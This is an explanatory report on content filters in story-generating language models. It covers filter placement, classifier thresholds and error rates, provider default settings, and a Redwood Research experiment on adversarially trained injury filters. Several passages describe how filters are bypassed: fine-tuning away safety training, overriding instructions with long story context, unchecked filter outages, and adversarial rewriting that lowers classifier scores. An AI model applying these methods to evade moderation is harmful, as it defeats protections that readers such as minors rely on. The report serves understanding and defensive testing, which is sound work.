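# Default content filters in story-generating language models: how they work, how they fail and what they hold back

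## How content filters for generated text work

A content filter for generated text keeps certain kinds of writing from reaching a reader. It may be a separate program or a behavior that developers have trained into the language model. Services that let a model write stories or play characters use such filters mainly against sexual content, graphic violence, hate and the encouragement of self-harm. These services do open-ended text generation, which means producing text with no single correct answer, such as the next paragraph of a story or a character's reply. A default content filter is the filter as the provider set it, whether strict, lax or off, before any user or developer changed it.

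The protection a default filter gives depends a good deal on where it sits in the system, which determines what text it works on and who can remove it.

### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *DIESEL* (Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of how it writes. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A sampling procedure then picks a token, usually one of the more probable ones, and adds it to the text. The model repeats these steps on the longer text until it produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. No step in this loop checks the text against a rule about content.

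A base model has gone through only the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of books, articles and forum threads. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave a base model the start of an office story in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the finished text, David wants the same job and writes her a lukewarm reference. The opening made a betrayal likely even though nobody asked for one.

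A language model estimates what is likely to come next, given the text so far. With the same weights (the numbers it learned in training), it is likely to continue a bedtime story gently and a slasher novel with gore. A base model has no separate rule for what to leave out.

### Five places to restrict content

Filtering can start with the training data, where developers drop documents before the model learns from them. Most do this crudely. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), the usual filters remove a small amount of text, based on web address or explicit profanity. Some developers go further. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists "not safe for work" text among the material its developers filtered out. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses language models to grade web documents on five levels of risk, and uses 600,000 graded samples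 to tune the cut-off.

Data selection happens before a user types anything, so it cannot respond to a particular story. It can also remove useful text. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) warns that keyword and domain blocklists can accidentally discard large amounts of data. The benefit varies with the kind of content. The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) produced models that lacked dangerous biological knowledge and resisted attempts to restore it, but the paper finds no such durable effect for toxic writing or compliance with harmful requests. A plausible reason is that a recipe consists of facts that can be left out of the training data, whereas a model can put together a cruel scene from words and situations that appear in ordinary books. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) even argues for keeping some of the bad material. Adding more text from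 the forum 4chan to the training data made the base model more toxic, but, up to a certain share, it also made the model less toxic after the researchers steered it towards clean output. Undoing data selection requires access to the weights, because the model has to be fine-tuned, that is, trained further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. For erotica or gore, such texts are not hard to find.

In safety training, which follows the first phase, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, strengthening the responses they want and weakening harmful ones, until the model itself declines or softens certain content. Beam's developers trained a second model for safety alone and merged its behaviour into the final one. Safety training has an advantage over any separate program because it acts on everything the model is working from, including earlier chapters. Marks and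 colleagues argue that this phase mostly refines one character, the Assistant, and leaves in place the model's ability to produce all the others, though they are unsure how complete that account is. If it is roughly right, it may explain why safety training is weaker in fiction, since the training applies directly to a blunt request to the assistant but less to a long story in a villain's voice. Removing safety training takes fine-tuning, which people have already done for models with public weights. Ganon and colleagues ran their tests on ready-made "uncensored" versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. Users of a hosted model don't have the weights, so they can't remove the training unless the provider offers a way to do it.

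A service can also filter with instructions, which take less work to set up. It places text before the story, usually out of the user's sight, asking, for example, that everything stay suitable for teenagers. This text conditions the model's output just as a story's opening does, and it can work well. Marks and colleagues note that in 2021 researchers got a rudimentary assistant out of a pretrained model by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. But forty pages of grim story also condition the next token, and they may outweigh two lines of instruction. Anyone who controls the full prompt can remove the restriction by deleting those lines.

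In the remaining places, the filters are external programs that check the prompt or the output and can block it without changing the model. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes both checks for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. Classifiers rate the prompt and the completion for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each on four levels of severity. If the prompt rates too high, the caller gets an error instead of a continuation. A prompt check misses whatever the model adds, such as a violent scene that could follow the harmless prompt "She opened the cellar door".

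An output check is the most direct of the five because it works on the text that the reader would get. When an application streams text to the screen as the model produces it, Microsoft's service keeps sending segments until the filter detects something, so the reader has already seen the start of the scene. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes scores that arrive only after the full output is available. OpenAI tells developers to treat those scores as signals for their own policy, which leaves the blocking to the application. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and the response carries an error note. An application that doesn't check for the note will show the text as though it had passed. Removing an external filter requires no training, only a change to a setting where the provider offers one, or an edit to the program by someone who runs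 it.

Ganon and colleagues' method filters text during generation, after the instructions and before the output check. At each step it takes the *k* most probable next tokens, appends each one in turn to the response so far, and measures how similar in meaning the result is to plain descriptions such as "violence and violent crimes". The safety score is 1 minus the highest similarity to any of those descriptions. The method then adds a weighted version of this score to each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. The weight grows when the candidates differ a lot in safety and falls to zero when they are all equally safe. If even the safest candidate scores below a fixed limit, generation stops and a standard refusal replaces the text. This gives the model some chance to steer a story away from forbidden content before writing it, but requires extra computation for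 every token.

### Blocklists, classifiers and judges

The simplest external filter uses a blocklist, a list of words or patterns that trigger a block when they appear in the text. It is fast, and anyone can read the list to find out why it blocked a passage. But it ignores context, so a list that includes "murder" also blocks "a murder of crows". It also misses misspelled words and cruelty described in ordinary language.

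A classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the one OpenAI built. OpenAI replaced the last layer of a small GPT model with eight separate outputs, one per category, and trained the model on labelled examples. Such a model can pick up context that a word list cannot, but not always reliably. Earlier versions rated the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. They also flagged "all immigrants", possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples with that phrase were hateful. Lopsided training data can make a classifier flag phrases regardless of context, as a blocklist does, but without a list that people can inspect.

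The third approach uses a language model as a judge. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model that takes a written policy along with the text, so an operator could in principle allow killings in a detective story but forbid instructions for poisoning. The model has a fast mode that returns only a verdict and a slower one that gives reasons first. Classifiers and judges overlap. *Llama Guard* (2023), for example, presents a language model built to classify both sides of a conversation.

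*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) measures about 10 seconds per verdict for a judge that writes out its reasoning and 68 milliseconds for a guard that returns only a label. The label-only guard was also more accurate on model responses. A small classifier can also perform nearly as well as much larger models. The one in *GLiGuard* (2026) is 23 to 90 times smaller than the models it is compared with, and on prompts it comes within 1.7 points of the best of them on a 100-point score that combines catching harmful text with avoiding false alarms.

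In the broadest comparison, *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) ran 33 systems from 17 developers through the same tests. On content moderation, the best specialised classifiers and the best general models used as judges both caught 93–96% of harmful texts, and the classifiers ran about five times faster at the median. The accuracy figures may not hold for a story service, because the tests included only unambiguous cases and much fiction is borderline.

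Violence, which is common in stories, seems harder for filters to classify than sexual content. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), a GPT model working on OpenAI's published moderation data recovered 94% of the texts labelled sexual, 56% of those labelled violent and 35% of those labelled graphically violent. Some of the rest may have received a related label instead of being passed as harmless. OpenAI's own classifier showed the same pattern in 2022, scoring 0.97 on sexual content, 0.74 on violence and 0.61 on graphic violence, where 1 is perfect. Both results depend on OpenAI's labels, which may explain part of the difficulty.

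### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A score is not yet a decision. The threshold is the score above which the filter blocks a text. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) spells out the arithmetic for a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe". The model assigns a raw score to each word, *s* for safe and *u* for unsafe, and the probability of unsafe is

p = exp(*u*) / (exp(*s*) + exp(*u*)).

The filter blocks a text when *p* reaches the threshold. If *u* exceeds *s* by 1, *p* is about 0.73, so a threshold of 0.7 blocks the text and one of 0.8 lets it through. *p* measures how likely a text is to be unsafe and takes no account of how bad it is. Google's *Safety settings* page describes the filters for its Gemini models the same way. "The robot punched me" may score higher than "The robot slashed me up", though the second describes worse violence.

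Every threshold produces two kinds of error. The false negative rate is the share of forbidden texts that the filter lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it blocks. Take an invented filter and 1,000 continuations:

| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden texts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable texts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The false negative rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%, and the false positive rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Lowering the threshold moves texts from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, so the filter misses fewer harmful texts but blocks more harmless ones. OpenAI's help page *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* explains that some safe outputs will get a warning so that fewer harmful ones get through.

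The share of forbidden text that readers see depends on both rates and on how common forbidden text is before filtering. In the table, 10 of the 865 texts that pass are forbidden, a little over 1%. When Markov and colleagues sampled OpenAI's traffic at random, only 3.4% of texts received any undesired label. At that level, the same filter would let through about 3 forbidden texts per 1,000 checked, and about 60% of the texts it blocked would be acceptable. On a horror service where half of all continuations are forbidden, the same filter would let through about 50 forbidden texts and 475 acceptable ones per 1,000, so nearly one in ten of the texts readers see would be forbidden.

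### One continuation through the system

Suppose a player of a fantasy game types, "The knight forces the cellar door." The service adds its instructions and the story so far, and a prompt check scores the player's line and passes it. The model then writes four candidate continuations, which a classifier scores 0.81, 0.64, 0.22 and 0.58 for violence. Only the third is below the threshold of 0.5, so the player gets that one and cannot tell that the others existed. Generating several candidates and showing only one that passes the filter is called rejection sampling. AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* describes this arrangement in a live text-adventure service, which replaces a candidate that fails with another.

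If each candidate independently fails the filter with probability *q*, all four fail with probability *q*⁴. In a quiet scene where *q* is 5%, this happens once in 160,000 turns. In a battle scene where *q* is 90%, it happens in about two turns out of three. The service can generate more candidates, but it needs a limit. In an experiment with a filtered story generator, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave up on a continuation after 100 attempts (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). When no candidate passes, AI Dungeon shows the player a message that explains what happened and offers ways to continue. Google's service returns an error code and no text to the developer's application, which determines what the reader sees.

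Drawing again repairs only the failures that the filter caught. A forbidden candidate with a low score goes straight to the screen.

### OpenAI's early GPT-3 filter

A probability threshold could change the result of the filter that OpenAI offered for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The filter was itself a language model that read a developer's text and returned one token: 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe. Label 2 produced many false alarms, so OpenAI's sample code accepted it only if its log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, was at least -0.355. This corresponds to a probability of about 70%. Otherwise, the code used whichever of 0 and 1 was more probable, and kept the 2 only if neither was available. *Get warning level of text from GPT-3* (robgon-art, 2021) reproduces this code, and *ProdRev* (2025) states the same rule as a formula for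 screening product reviews.

One developer had the model produce a list of animals, including bee, mouse, duck and chicken, that ended with a remark about Japanese words. The filter returned label 2 with a log-probability of -0.35437. This is a probability of 70.16%, just above the 70.12% cut-off, so the list counted as unsafe. The developer posted the case on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output as unsafe*. The first reply got the direction of the rule backwards and declared the list "good to go", but a later reply corrected the mistake. Log-probabilities are negative, and a number closer to zero means more certainty.

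The rule could also pass text that the filter had rated more likely unsafe than not. If the filter gave 60% to unsafe, 25% to safe and 15% to sensitive, the unsafe label (2) fell short of 70%, so the code chose the likelier of the other two and labeled the text safe. In practice the filter erred in both directions, although OpenAI said in another thread, *How does the content filter work?*, that it erred on the side of caution. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) relays a case in which a wholly positive text drew a warning, apparently for containing the word "lesbian".

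OpenAI required developers to add the filter to their applications as a separate request. In *Applying the content filter*, a founder without technical training wonders whether the filter's one-token limit means that the product can only answer in one word. OpenAI released its faster moderation endpoint in 2022 and named Inworld, a maker of AI characters, among the first users.

### Why fiction is hard to filter

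Most filter categories are defined by what a text depicts, but stories depict things that their authors do not endorse. OpenAI defines its violence category as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", so a filter that flags a murder mystery is applying the definition correctly. The example in the moderation guide is a single frame from a war film, which scores 0.86 for violence. Markov and colleagues recognised the problem from the start. Their labels count "I will kill you" as violence, though they concede that the sentence may be unobjectionable in fiction. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour* offers a finer rule, under which a text that quotes or reports something harmful is unsafe only if its author approves of it or encourages it. That rule settles many cases in journalism, but when a model and a user write a story together, through a narrator who may be lying,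 it is much less clear whose endorsement would count.

The meaning of a passage can also depend on much earlier turns. For example, the narrator might mention a lodger's nut allergy in the third turn of a story, and in the thirtieth the landlady might serve him almond cake and watch him eat it. A filter that scores only the newest passage can't connect the cake to the allergy. Giving the filter the whole story helps in this case, but a long adventure will contain a fight somewhere, and the filter then has to determine whether the new passage adds to the violence.

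A blocklist of any length would miss the cake scene, because the scene contains no forbidden word. Writers commonly imply harm instead of stating it, without thinking about filters. Filters can also flag harmless text. OpenAI warns that its classifier can flag a refusal because it discusses the harmful content being refused.

### Disabled, bypassed or missed

A default filter can fail in three ways. Someone may disable it by changing a setting, the software or the model. Someone may bypass it, getting forbidden content through while the filter is still on. Or the filter may miss forbidden content that nobody was trying to get through.

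Disabling a filter, bypassing it and having it miss something affect different people. An adult who disables a filter on a private story gets what he asked for, and a default he can turn off was never going to restrain him. Whether he should be able to turn it off is a question about access. Bypassing a filter takes effort and intent, so it mostly concerns providers who want to prevent certain text from being generated at all. Misses affect the people who relied on the filter. AI Dungeon acknowledged that players using its old Safe Mode "sometimes encountered uncomfortable situations". A service that returns unfiltered responses while its filter is down has the same effect on those people, even though the filter never ran.

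Each kind of failure also needs its own evidence. A false negative rate measured on ordinary stories helps estimate how often the filter misses content in ordinary use, but it is nearly useless for predicting what a determined user can get through. Tests with determined users are similarly poor evidence of how often the filter misses content in ordinary stories. No error rate applies when the filter is off.

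## Default settings in current services and who can change them

Several large providers leave content filters off by default. Google does this with the adjustable filters for its current Gemini models. OpenAI offers developers a moderation service but doesn't run it for them, and Fireworks, which hosts other companies' models, adds no filter of its own. Microsoft filters prompts and outputs by default and limits who can turn the filtering off.

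Developers control most of these settings. A company that builds a story app on Gemini or GPT connects to the model through an API, an interface between programs, and chooses the filter settings in its own code. The app's readers usually can't see those settings, and the provider's documented defaults apply only if the developer hasn't changed them. In a consumer product such as ChatGPT, the user, a parent or an employer may control the settings.

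Some filters cannot be turned off. Providers reserve these mostly for serious crimes and dangers to the public, such as the sexual abuse of children or help with making weapons. Filters for the sex and violence common in adult fiction, where they exist, are mostly adjustable.

### Google's Gemini models

As of 27 October 2026, Google's *Safety settings* page lists five adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety measures. For each category, developers can block only text with a high probability of being unsafe, or also block text with a medium or low probability. The default is "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and every later model, which Google justifies by citing "the model's inherent safety", presumably meaning its safety training. Google advises developers to change the settings only if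 their application consistently requires it.

Google is less confident in *Safety and content filters*, written for cloud customers and current on 9 June 2026, where it warns that Gemini models can still produce harmful responses, especially when someone explicitly asks for them. The two positions are compatible, since a model may rarely write anything harmful unprompted and still do so on request. But users of a story app routinely make such requests, so a default that relies on the model to avoid harmful content suits an office assistant better than an interactive horror novel.

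None of Gemini's adjustable filter categories covers violence as such. Google defines dangerous content as text that promotes or enables dangerous activities, and a graphic killing in a story does neither. Setting every filter to its strictest level would therefore not target gore, although a classifier might still flag some of it. Google suggests that a maker of video game dialogue might want to allow more text that the filter rates as dangerous.

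The thresholds also depend on the probability that a scene is harmful, not on how strong it is. A filter set to block only high probabilities could block the sentence about a punching robot in Google's pair and allow the one about a slashing robot.

Google Cloud's version of the API adds a severity score and by default uses it alongside the probability score. According to Google, the medium threshold blocks a text when its probability or severity is medium or high. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers current on 26 October 2026, gives examples of texts whose two scores differ. Friendly insults may score high on probability and low on severity, while a historical discussion that mentions violence may score low on probability and high on severity. If either score is enough to block a text, the filter blocks both. Adding severity this way blocks more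 violent scenes without letting more harmless ones through. Google Cloud's web console uses only probability, so the same passage at the same threshold could pass there and be blocked through the API.

Two settings let a developer turn off all blocking. "Off" returns no ratings, while "block none" still returns them so that the developer's application can do its own moderation. Because "Off" is the default, an application whose developer changed nothing receives no ratings that might reveal a problem. On Google Cloud, "block none" is also restricted to certain customers, whereas "Off" needs no permission.

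Google doesn't update the adjustable filter on its cloud service for model versions it has already released. If a version's filter handles some kind of scene badly, it will keep doing so until the developer moves to a newer model.

In its guide for app developers, which covers the recent Gemini 4 Argon, Google describes a fixed layer of protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. These protections run on every prompt and response, and developers cannot disable them. The fixed layer also has separate filters that block child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data such as bank account numbers. A request can therefore fail even when every adjustable filter is off, which is relevant to the 2026 complaints about Google AI Studio discussed later. This layer does little for readers who want to avoid gore or explicit sex between adults.

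### Microsoft's Azure

Microsoft sells access to models from OpenAI and other companies through its Azure cloud, in a service it now calls Foundry. The service's text filters rate severity as safe, low, medium or high, and by default they block anything medium or high in all four categories, in both prompts and outputs. Microsoft listed these defaults on a page current on 16 May 2026 and repeated them in a configuration guide a month later. The default for OpenAI's image generators on Azure also blocks low severity, so a mildly violent scene can be allowed as text but blocked as an image.

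"Medium" means different things on Azure and Google. Azure's filter blocks content based on severity, while Google's nearest equivalent setting, "block some", blocks on medium probability in the standard Gemini API. A studio that moves its game from one to the other can't copy its settings and expect the new filter to allow the same scenes.

According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, as it stood on 9 December 2025, every customer can choose whether blocking starts at low, medium or high severity, with separate settings for prompts and outputs. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter partly or fully off, or to use a mode that labels texts without blocking them. Only "managed customers" could apply, and Microsoft said that nobody could become a managed customer at that time.

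On those terms, a new horror-game studio could relax the violence filter but not remove it, and text that the classifier rated high in severity would stay blocked. For most customers, the filter is therefore neither fully adjustable nor fully fixed, because they can lower it only to a set minimum. It is the closest thing to a fixed filter on violent fiction in any of these services. The terms may have changed since. Microsoft's guide of June 2026 doesn't mention approval, and both documents apply to the older "classic" version of its portal.

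Microsoft has looser rules for its check for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the model, than for its required content filter. The jailbreak check is on by default, but any customer may switch it off without approval.

Azure also lets a developer specify a filter configuration in each request, which overrides the one set for the model. A story app could therefore use a strict filter for a fourteen-year-old and a looser one for adults. The app would need another way to find out readers' ages, because Azure's filter settings don't identify them.

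### OpenAI's API

OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, current on 29 September 2026, recommends that developers use OpenAI's free Moderation API or their own filter. Neither runs unless the developer sets it up. Developers can also request moderation scores with the generated text instead of making a separate call. OpenAI notes that "the model still generates normally", so the application has to do any blocking itself.

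OpenAI runs some checks itself, including a classifier that sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, according to a guide current on 23 November 2026. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

OpenAI can also act against a single user if the developer sends an anonymous identifier for each person. It may delay a response while it runs further checks, or it may block the identifier, a step it says it cannot currently reverse. Developers don't have to send identifiers, but without them one reckless user can put the whole app's access at risk.

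These checks have little to do with stories. OpenAI says it currently restricts identifiers over risky or suspicious biological or chemical activity. Its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, current on 31 July 2026, describes similar checks on biology and cybersecurity in ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex. A thriller with a convincing laboratory scene might conceivably trigger one. An ordinary murder or sex scene falls outside the checks' stated purpose, and if the developer adds no filter, safety training is the main restraint on it.

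OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance*, as it stood on 3 June 2026, contractually requires organisations that serve minors to take reasonable steps to keep content age-appropriate, which may include content filters and, where suitable, age checks. OpenAI reserves the right to audit these organisations and may suspend those that repeatedly fail to comply. This gives developers a reason to add a filter, but a children's story app without one would still receive text from the API until somebody noticed.

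### ChatGPT's age checks and the shelved adult mode

ChatGPT has no adult mode, though OpenAI spent months preparing one. Chief executive Sam Altman announced the plan in October 2025. In December, Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, said she expected it to launch in the first quarter of 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction in ChatGPT ahead of Adult Mode release* (2026) reported that the company began rolling out age prediction worldwide on 20 January as part of the preparations, with the European Union to follow some weeks later.

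OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotica mode twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which drew on the *Financial Times*. OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). On 6 September the mode still had no launch date and the existing restrictions on erotica still applied, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica. OpenAI's help pages from October and November on age prediction and sensitive content do not mention the mode.

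OpenAI kept the age checks and now uses them to restrict content. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version without romantic language or implied feelings, and began to enrol every user it detected as under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Adults can leave the teen version by proving their age, but this doesn't unlock erotica.

According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, updated in mid-November 2026, the system sorts accounts using signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account. It can place an account in the teen version even if its holder gave an adult date of birth. A person who objects can verify their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. After verification, OpenAI stops running the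 prediction on that account.

OpenAI admits that its age prediction is not perfect. When the system moves an adult into the teen version, he receives an email and a prompt to verify his age, so he learns of the mistake and can usually correct it. A fifteen-year-old whom the system takes for an adult gets no such notice and has little reason to complain. OpenAI's help page gives no rate for either error.

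The ChatGPT setting that matters most for fiction is "Reduce sensitive content". OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, updated in October 2026, says that the setting makes the model more cautious about graphic violence, gore and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. It is on by default for teenagers, who can't turn it off. A parent with a linked account may be able to turn it off, though other teen protections can remain. When OpenAI identifies a teen account as belonging to an adult, it turns the setting off automatically, and the adult can turn it back on. In some workplaces and schools, an administrator decides whether the setting is on.

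Changes to the setting may apply only to new conversations. If a parent turns it on during a long, violent role-play, the story may continue as before.

The firmest limit concerns the sexualisation of minors. When ChatGPT detects a request for child sexual abuse material, it ends the conversation and shows a warning, and OpenAI may suspend the account, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* in November 2026. This procedure covers personal accounts on the web and in the mobile apps, but not yet business or education workspaces, voice mode or the desktop apps. These exclusions apply to the warnings and suspensions, and don't imply that ChatGPT would write the material there.

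### Writing tools and open-weight models

Sudowrite, a writing tool for novelists, gave every user an "Unfiltered" mode for writing sex, violence or horror, which the company announced in *New Prose Generation Option* around October 2023. The writer supplies the main events of a chapter, picks the mode from a menu and receives a full draft. The company promised that the mode would "NEVER be offended", however extreme the events.

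Choosing the unfiltered mode from Sudowrite's menu replaces a more restrained model with Weaver, a separate model that Sudowrite fine-tuned to comply with requests and write unfiltered prose. Testing the restrained model therefore wouldn't show what Weaver writes. Sudowrite's announcement of the mode mentions no age check or subjects that remain forbidden, though the company may have had rules about both elsewhere. The announcement is also three years old, so the current product may differ.

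This arrangement does little to undermine the default when the user is an adult novelist. She has planned the chapter and asked for unrestrained prose, so a violent scene is unlikely to surprise her. But a teenager with an account would have found the same menu.

Open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for download, run on a user's own computer or through a host such as Fireworks. On 26 October 2025, Fireworks's answer to the question in the title of its help page *Can safety filters or content restrictions be disabled on text generation models?* was "No". Fireworks explains that the restrictions come from the original makers' training, so no API setting will remove them. The company adds no restrictions of its own.

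That "No" can mislead, because Fireworks has no filter for a developer to turn off, and the only default protection is the model's safety training. Fireworks acknowledges that built-in safety varies between models, so a developer who finds one too restrained can choose another. People who download the weights can also remove much of the training by fine-tuning, as the makers of the "uncensored" models in the previous section did. On such a host, a story app's default protection depends on the model, which its developer may have picked for its price or prose style.

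### The defaults compared

The dates in the table show when each provider's documentation was current.

| Service | Layer | Default state | Who can change it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API (October 2026) | External filter on prompts and outputs | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Developer | Protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons; a filter for sensitive personal data |
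| Azure OpenAI (June 2026; approval terms from December 2025) | External filter on prompts and outputs | On; blocks medium and high severity | Developer can move the threshold; turning it off needs approval | Blocking of high severity, for customers without approval |
| OpenAI API (September to November 2026) | Moderation scores for prompts and outputs | Not in use until the developer asks for them | Developer | OpenAI's own checks on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |
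| ChatGPT (October and November 2026) | "Reduce sensitive content" setting | On for teens; off when a teen account becomes an adult one | Adult user, parent or workspace administrator | Block on sexual content involving minors; some other teen protections |
| Sudowrite (about October 2023) | Choice of model | "Unfiltered" is one option in a menu | Any user | Nothing stated in the announcement |
| Fireworks (October 2025) | Safety training only | As the model's maker trained it | Developer, by choosing another model | No API setting alters the training |
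| AI Dungeon | Output check | One of three levels | Player | See the section on AI Dungeon |

Apart from Azure's block on high-severity content, the fixed protections in the table barely restrict violence or sex between adults in fiction. They apply to fiction mainly when a story sexualises a child. Otherwise, what a service will write depends on the model's training and on whoever controls the adjustable settings. On four of the seven services, that is the developer rather than the reader.

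### What the documentation leaves open

Documentation is good evidence of what default setting a provider intends and who can change it, but it can be wrong even on those points. Google's page for cloud customers gives "Off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Further down, in the instructions for sending requests directly over the web, a list of thresholds still marks medium as the default, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the example model. A developer who read only those instructions could launch a story app believing that a filter was running.

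These providers don't publish their filters' error rates alongside the settings. Microsoft advises customers to test their own applications, then add the filter and measure again. OpenAI cautions that its "Reduce sensitive content" setting makes certain responses less likely but doesn't guarantee that every response will be suitable.

Tests by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, found that the guardrails OpenAI had promised for ChatGPT for Teens were not working as described. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported the results on 7 October 2026, seven weeks after the service launched. A parent who had read only the help pages would have known which protections were on, but could not have known that they weren't working as described.

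The same documents give no figures for how many people change a default. Google doesn't state how many developers turn on a Gemini filter, and Microsoft doesn't state how many customers have approval to turn one off. Reuters reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, but OpenAI's help pages don't give the number of accounts it treats as teenagers' or the number of adults who switch "Reduce sensitive content" back on. The missing figure matters most for Gemini, whose adjustable filters are off by default. That default affects few readers if nearly every developer of a story app turns a filter on, but if most developers don't, their readers depend on safety training for almost everything outside the fixed categories.

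## An experiment on a filtered story generator

The closest controlled test of a story filter is still a 2022 study from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Ziegler and colleagues tried to stop a language model from ever writing an injury into a story. They expected future AI systems to work in settings where a single failure could be catastrophic, and they wanted to practise preventing rare failures on a harmless substitute, injuries in fan fiction.

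The experiment had to measure two kinds of reliability. Average-case reliability is how rarely a filter fails on text from ordinary use. Worst-case reliability is how well it handles the hardest text anyone can find or construct. Redwood's filter did very well on ordinary stories but much less well when people tried to fool it.

### The task and the data

The system received three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth. The new sentence failed if it introduced an injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury already mentioned was worse than the reader would expect. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury, as did illness and death. Redwood chose injuries because people without special training can usually recognise them, but some cases in fan fiction were unclear. Damage to robots and skeletons didn't count, and the labellers had to ask about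 vampires and the Terminator.

The stories came from a 300-gigabyte archive of the website fanfiction.net. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write the continuations. They used only the first part of the archive in alphabetical order, which contained so many stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider that the model kept adding him to unrelated stories.

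The filter was a separate classifier with 304 million parameters, which scored the prompt and the continuation together. Its first training set held 166,210 labelled passages. Injuries are uncommon in randomly chosen fan fiction, so the researchers searched for passages likely to contain them, such as those that contained the word "sliced" and mentioned a weapon but no food. About 10% of the resulting set was injurious. To make the classifier more cautious, the researchers counted a passage as injurious if a labeller had answered "Unsure".

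### Three rounds of adversarial training

Adversarial training means finding texts that a model misclassifies and training the model on them. Redwood first trained a baseline classifier without any such texts, then collected them in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote passages by hand that they considered injurious but the classifier scored as harmless, which gave 1,492 training examples. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier still scored as harmless, adding 12,514 examples. In the third, contractors rewrote injurious passages with software that helped them lower the classifier's score, adding 4,904.

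Labellers judged 62% of the software-assisted examples injurious, 46% of the handwritten ones and only 21% of the paraphrases. Paraphrasing presumably often removed the injury.

The researchers trained a new classifier after each round. All four classifiers learned from the same number of passages, with the adversarial examples replacing ordinary ones, so any difference between them would come from the kind of data.

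### A very strict threshold

The researchers wanted the lowest threshold that would leave the stories about as good as before. They had contractors compare pairs of unfiltered continuations and choose the better one, with a tie counted as half a win. From these choices they could estimate filtered text's win rate against unfiltered text at any threshold. A win rate of 50% would mean filtering did not change the stories' quality on average. They picked the lowest threshold that kept the bottom of the win rate's 95% confidence interval above 48%.

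The thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the filter blocked a sentence if the classifier gave it at least about a 1-in-500 chance of being injurious. In a follow-up check on 5,000 prompts, raters preferred the filtered sentence 49.2% to 49.6% of the time, depending on the classifier. For one of the four classifiers, the margin of error just excludes 50%, so filtering may have reduced quality very slightly.

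A service can use such a strict filter only if the generator can try again. During rejection sampling, the filter rejected 50–60% of the candidates, and for some prompts it rejected all 100. Many of those prompts described fights or deaths, where almost any natural next sentence involves an injury. Oddly, the classifier trained on paraphrases also rejected every candidate after a passage about brewing a potion and after one about fishing.

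The quality score is also an average over randomly chosen passages, most of them peaceful, so the filter could spoil nearly every sword fight and still score close to 50%.

### Misses in ordinary stories

For the final test, the researchers collected 100,033 new passages without searching for injuries. The labellers found 2,447 of them injurious, or 2.4%.

| Classifier | Threshold | Injurious texts missed, of 2,447 | Harmless texts blocked |
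|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.174% | 2 | 25.5% |
| With handwritten attacks | 0.208% | 3 | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases as well | 0.174% | 2 | 27.8% |
| With software-assisted attacks as well | 0.18% | 2 | 24.5% |

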